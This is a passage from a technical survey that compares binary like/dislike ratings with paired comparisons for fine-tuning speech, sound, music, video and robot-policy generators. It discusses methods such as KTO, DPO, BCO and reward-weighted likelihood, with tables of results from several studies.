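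Noise in the ratings probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers instead of the raters. It was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text with a single rater, and 0.81 and 0.74 when the ratings of nine people were averaged. These figures cover differences between all 200 answers, and the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which decides the winner, may be less reliable.

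People also rated spoken answers about 6 points higher than written ones, and length raised the ratings of spoken answers less. A uniform shift of 6 points would cancel when two spoken answers are compared, but it matters for single ratings. If a developer counts ratings above 70 as likes, a written answer rated 67 would become a like when read aloud, because its rating would rise to 73.

Reusing text labels for speech is therefore risky in either format, because the order of the answers can change when people hear them. Single ratings are especially risky because the level of the ratings can change too. The study used answers written to be read, so its results cover reused text labels but not answers written to be heard. It also shows that one click on a spoken answer provides little information.

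### Labels on single sound clips

People have rated individual outputs more often for sound than for speech. Liao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BATON*, worked with TANGO, an open model that turns a description into a ten-second sound clip. It often left out a sound or put the sounds in the wrong order. GPT-4 wrote 962 descriptions with two or three sounds each, such as a helicopter followed by an engine starting, and TANGO made five clips for each. Annotators marked 2,763 of the clips as matching or not, or skipped them:

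| What annotators judged | Clips | Matching | Not matching | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all the sounds present? | 1,431 | 56.1% | 28.4% | 15.5% |
| Are they in the right order? | 1,332 | 37.8% | 59.4% | 2.8% |

Liao and colleagues chose binary labels because whether a sound is missing is a matter of fact, and said that judgements of sound quality or emotion would need more detailed labels. They trained a classifier on the binary labels, then fine-tuned TANGO on clips it had generated, multiplying each clip's denoising error by the classifier's predicted rating. They also included the ordinary training loss on real recordings, at half the weight.

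BATON is a reward-weighted likelihood method, like the 2023 experiment with Stable Diffusion, not a version of KTO. If the classifier correctly predicts the chance that people mark a clip as matching, the weighted part of the loss trains the model toward $p^+$, here the distribution of matching clips.

Listeners then rated the clips out of five. On the completeness task, the average score for matching the description rose from 3.70 to 4.42, and sound quality rose from 4.05 to 4.55. On the order task, matching rose from 3.83 to 4.41 and quality from 4.15 to 4.68. An automatic measure of distance from real recordings got slightly worse on both tasks, rising from 2.81 to 3.02 for completeness and from 4.02 to 4.31 for order. The listening scores are good evidence that a few thousand single labels can fix a specific fault, though the main comparison does not include a pairwise method trained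 on the same labels.

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) argue in *TangoFlux* that labelling audio clips by hand is impractical on a large scale. In each of five rounds, their model generates five clips for each of 20,000 descriptions, and CLAP, a network that measures how well a sound matches a text, selects the best and the worst. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO. With DPO alone, the denoising error rose on the winning clips as well as the losing ones, so the team added the ordinary denoising loss on the winners.

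Hung and colleagues report that their pairs gave better results than BATON's data. This doesn't show that pairs are better than single labels, because Hung and colleagues also had many more clips, and theirs came from the current version of the model being trained, while BATON's came from an older model.

For music, *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) found that DPO on 32,000 pairs that people had compared did no better than DPO on the same number of pairs selected using several reward models. Human judgement may add little once the automatic scorers are good, or the paper's tests may not measure what the annotators noticed.

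### Ratings of music

Listeners can enjoy a piece without comparing it to another, so single ratings suit music. Researchers have mostly used them to train models that score new pieces. For *DRAGON* (2025), 63 people gave 2,301 ratings from 1 to 5 to 1,676 generated pieces. The team trained a network to predict these ratings and used its predictions as a reward. The prompt isn't an input to the network, so a pleasant piano ballad can score well even if the user asked for heavy metal.

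In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano model with GRPO, using an existing network's prediction of how listeners would rate each piece as the reward. The average rating rose in a small test with 14 listeners. Training for too long sharply reduced the variety of the music, a familiar risk of maximising a learned reward.

### Learning from melodies that break the rules

Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models for Lyric-to-Melody Generation with Rule-Based Musical Constraints*, train directly on dislikes. Their small language model receives a line of lyrics and writes a list of notes, each with a syllable, a pitch and a duration. A program checks the format, whether the lyrics are complete, whether the same pitch repeats too often, whether the durations are reasonable and whether an ordinary person could sing the notes.

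The team generated several melodies for each of 20,000 lyrics. When some melodies passed and others failed, they formed a pair, and these pairs made up about 90% of the data. The rest came from lyrics for which every melody failed. DPO can't use these failures, so the team trained with DPO on the pairs first and then on the failures alone with a loss that they call KTO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_u)}\left[\log\left(1 - \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

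Minimising this formula as printed would make the failures more probable, so a minus sign is presumably missing. With the sign restored, the formula is the disliked half of BCO's loss, not KTO's, with $\delta = 0$. This stage has no liked samples to balance the disliked ones, but the gradient from each failure shrinks as that failure becomes less probable.

The team compared the melodies with human ones for the same lyrics. The table gives the similarity of the pitches and durations, in per cent:

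| Training | Pitch, English | Duration, English | Pitch, Chinese | Duration, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30.4 | 36.5 | 27.0 | 40.0 |
| DPO | 31.2 | 37.3 | 30.8 | 41.0 |
| Dislikes only | 31.6 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 40.5 |
| DPO, then dislikes | 32.4 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 43.4 |

In English, the small set of failures helped slightly more than the much larger set of pairs. In Chinese, DPO helped more, and the combination did clearly better than either method alone. The combined model also broke all five kinds of rule least often. But it had two stages of training, while the others had one. Also, a good melody needn't resemble the one a human composer wrote.

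Ten volunteers with musical backgrounds gave the combined model's songs 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the human originals and 3.26 for the best earlier system. The volunteers didn't rate the model trained with DPO alone, so it isn't clear whether listeners would notice the effect of the extra dislikes.

### Reward-weighted regression for video

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected both individual scores and paired comparisons for video in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They generated 108,000 videos with 12 models. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs on visual quality, motion and how well the video matched its prompt, and the same annotators scored each video from 1 to 5.

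The team trained one reward model on the scores and another on the comparisons. The comparison model did better at every dataset size. As with chatbot answers, annotators could often choose between two videos they had given the same score. However, the test was to predict comparisons, which gave the comparison model an advantage.

Liu and colleagues then used their final reward model, VideoReward, to label the training videos, and trained another video generator in several ways. Flow-RWR is reward-weighted likelihood with the denoising error in place of the log-probability, and Flow-DPO is the pairwise method. The table gives the share of prompts on which VideoReward scored the trained model above the original:

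| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Match | Visual quality, hard prompts | Motion, hard prompts | Match, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, winners | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 57.8% | 76.1% | 57.8% |
| Flow-RWR | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 62.0% | 78.9% | 55.7% |
| Flow-DPO, constant $\beta$ | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| Flow-DPO, varying $\beta$ | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% | 38.0% |

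Flow-DPO with a constant $\beta$ beat Flow-RWR on everything except motion on the hard prompts. VideoReward supplied both the training labels and the scores behind these win rates, so they partly measure how well each method learned to score highly on VideoReward. The human evaluation compared Flow-DPO with the original model but not with Flow-RWR.

This result counts against reward-weighted likelihood, but it doesn't show that single ratings fail on video. Like the text version, Flow-RWR never pushes the model away from bad outputs. It also assumes that the outputs come from the reference model, but these videos came from 12 other generators. It was therefore supervised training on other models' videos with extra weight on the better ones, and its results are close to those of supervised training. Liu and colleagues didn't test KTO or BCO, which do use dislikes.

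The last row shows that the same pairwise loss can succeed or fail depending on how the likelihood surrogate weights the noise levels. A direct derivation makes $\beta$ smaller at high noise levels, and the model trained with that version matched the prompts worse than the original model did.

### BlockAlign's binary and pairwise versions

*BlockAlign* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two of the larger video generators in this literature, one with binary rewards and one with paired comparisons. Both make a video in 10 large steps instead of the usual 50. In each step, the model predicts the average velocity over a block, which is a stretch of the path from noise to video, so BlockAlign measures the denoising error on that average.

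The binary version used DiffusionNFT's mirrored velocity fields on RefVid-V4, a 30-billion-parameter model. Its labels came from pairs of videos, where the winner got a reward of 1 and the loser got 0. People had compared 5,000 of the pairs, and the team built others automatically from good reference videos and the model's own attempts to complete or replace them. The pairwise version used DPO on MiniMax-H3, a 33-billion-parameter model. The model generated four new videos for each prompt, and Gemini 4 Argon chose the best and the worst.

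Five people judged each comparison on 150 test prompts:

| Version | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original | Tie | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rewards, RefVid-V4 | 54.0% | 33.3% | 12.7% | 61.8% |
| Pairs, MiniMax-H3 | 51.3% | 34.7% | 14.0% | 59.7% |

Both improvements are statistically significant, but the models, data and sources of feedback all differ, so the similar results don't show that the two losses are equally good. A loss with a separate term for each video can, however, improve a large, recent generator. No one has tested whether it would work as well on videos that users had rated one at a time.

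The binary version had little of the protection that FlowCPO gets from its mirrored fields. Zhu and colleagues set $b = 1$ and replaced the old model with a copy of the trained model at every step. The two models are then identical when training computes the gradient, so the gradient for a disliked video is exactly the one that would directly raise its denoising error. Something else must have kept training stable, perhaps the low learning rate, the 1,500-step limit or the new videos in half of the training pairs.

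Measuring the error incorrectly hurt the model more than either loss improved it. When the team applied the ordinary denoising error to the separate predictions that make up each block's average, people preferred the original RefVid-V4 to the trained version by 70.0% to 20.7%.

### Why one rating says little about a clip

A single rating for a whole video doesn't show which frames were at fault. If a hand has six fingers for half a second of a 15-second clip at 24 frames per second, the fault appears in 12 of the 360 frames. A viewer may dislike the whole clip because of it, and KTO or BCO would then train the model away from the entire clip, including the 348 frames with normal hands.

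Averaged scores, by contrast, can miss such a fault. An AI judge gave the original RefVid-V4 an average of 3.67 out of 5 and the trained model 3.71, a tiny difference compared with the 54.0% to 33.3% result among people. Zhu and colleagues explain that people heavily penalise brief deformities, while averaging over frames dilutes their effect on the score. When selecting training videos for MiniMax-H3, they therefore reject any candidate with a serious physical fault before ranking the rest. This makes the meaning of a dislike clearer, but the dislike still doesn't show where the fault is.

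In principle, enough ratings would solve the problem. Normal hands would appear in both liked and disliked clips, so their effects would cancel, while extra fingers would appear mostly in disliked clips. In paired comparisons, some of this cancellation happens within each pair, because two clips for the same prompt share much of their content. It has to happen across the dataset when clips are rated singly and come from unrelated prompts.

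Generating video takes a lot of compute. MiniMax-H3 took about a minute on eight high-end GPUs to generate a 15-second video, even with only 10 sampling steps. Training generated 48 videos per training step, or 72,000 in total, and took 200 hours on 96 GPUs. With the usual 50 sampling steps, it would have taken about 600 hours. A company with many users gets rated videos as a by-product of its service, while every comparison requires generating a second video. The compute needed for each video is therefore another reason to collect single ratings, even if each one is a weak signal.

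Comparisons of whole clips have their own biases. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that annotators favour slow motion when they give a single preference for a pair of independently generated videos, perhaps because a video with little movement has fewer chances to go wrong. It proposes comparing shorter segments instead. Token-level KTO does something similar for speech without asking raters for more detail, but it relies on token probabilities that a video generator doesn't supply. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, notes that small errors in single frames can accumulate over time, and that reliable judgements of motion and consistency are scarce and expensive.

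### Folding clothes

Diffusion models can also generate a robot's movements. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) tested KTO and DPO on a two-armed robot that folds trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. For each preferred way of folding, they labeled 60 demonstrations of it as likes and 60 demonstrations of an unwanted way as dislikes. A person demonstrated the fold or took over from the robot, so the labels apply to examples of how to fold rather than to the robot's own attempts.

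RKO adds weights to Diffusion-KTO. A liked demonstration gets more weight if the robot's camera saw something similar in a disliked one, and a disliked demonstration gets more weight if it resembles many liked ones. This concentrates training on situations where the two ways of folding start from nearly the same view but require different movements. It also restores some of the information that a pair would provide, without requiring fixed pairs.

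In tests on real garments, Moletta and colleagues found that the methods using disliked demonstrations, particularly RKO, performed better and needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary fine-tuning on the liked ones. This is useful for small datasets because demonstrations are slow to collect. But the experiment used equal numbers of likes and dislikes for the same garments, so its ratings were much closer to paired data than to a log of whatever a robot's owner happened to rate.
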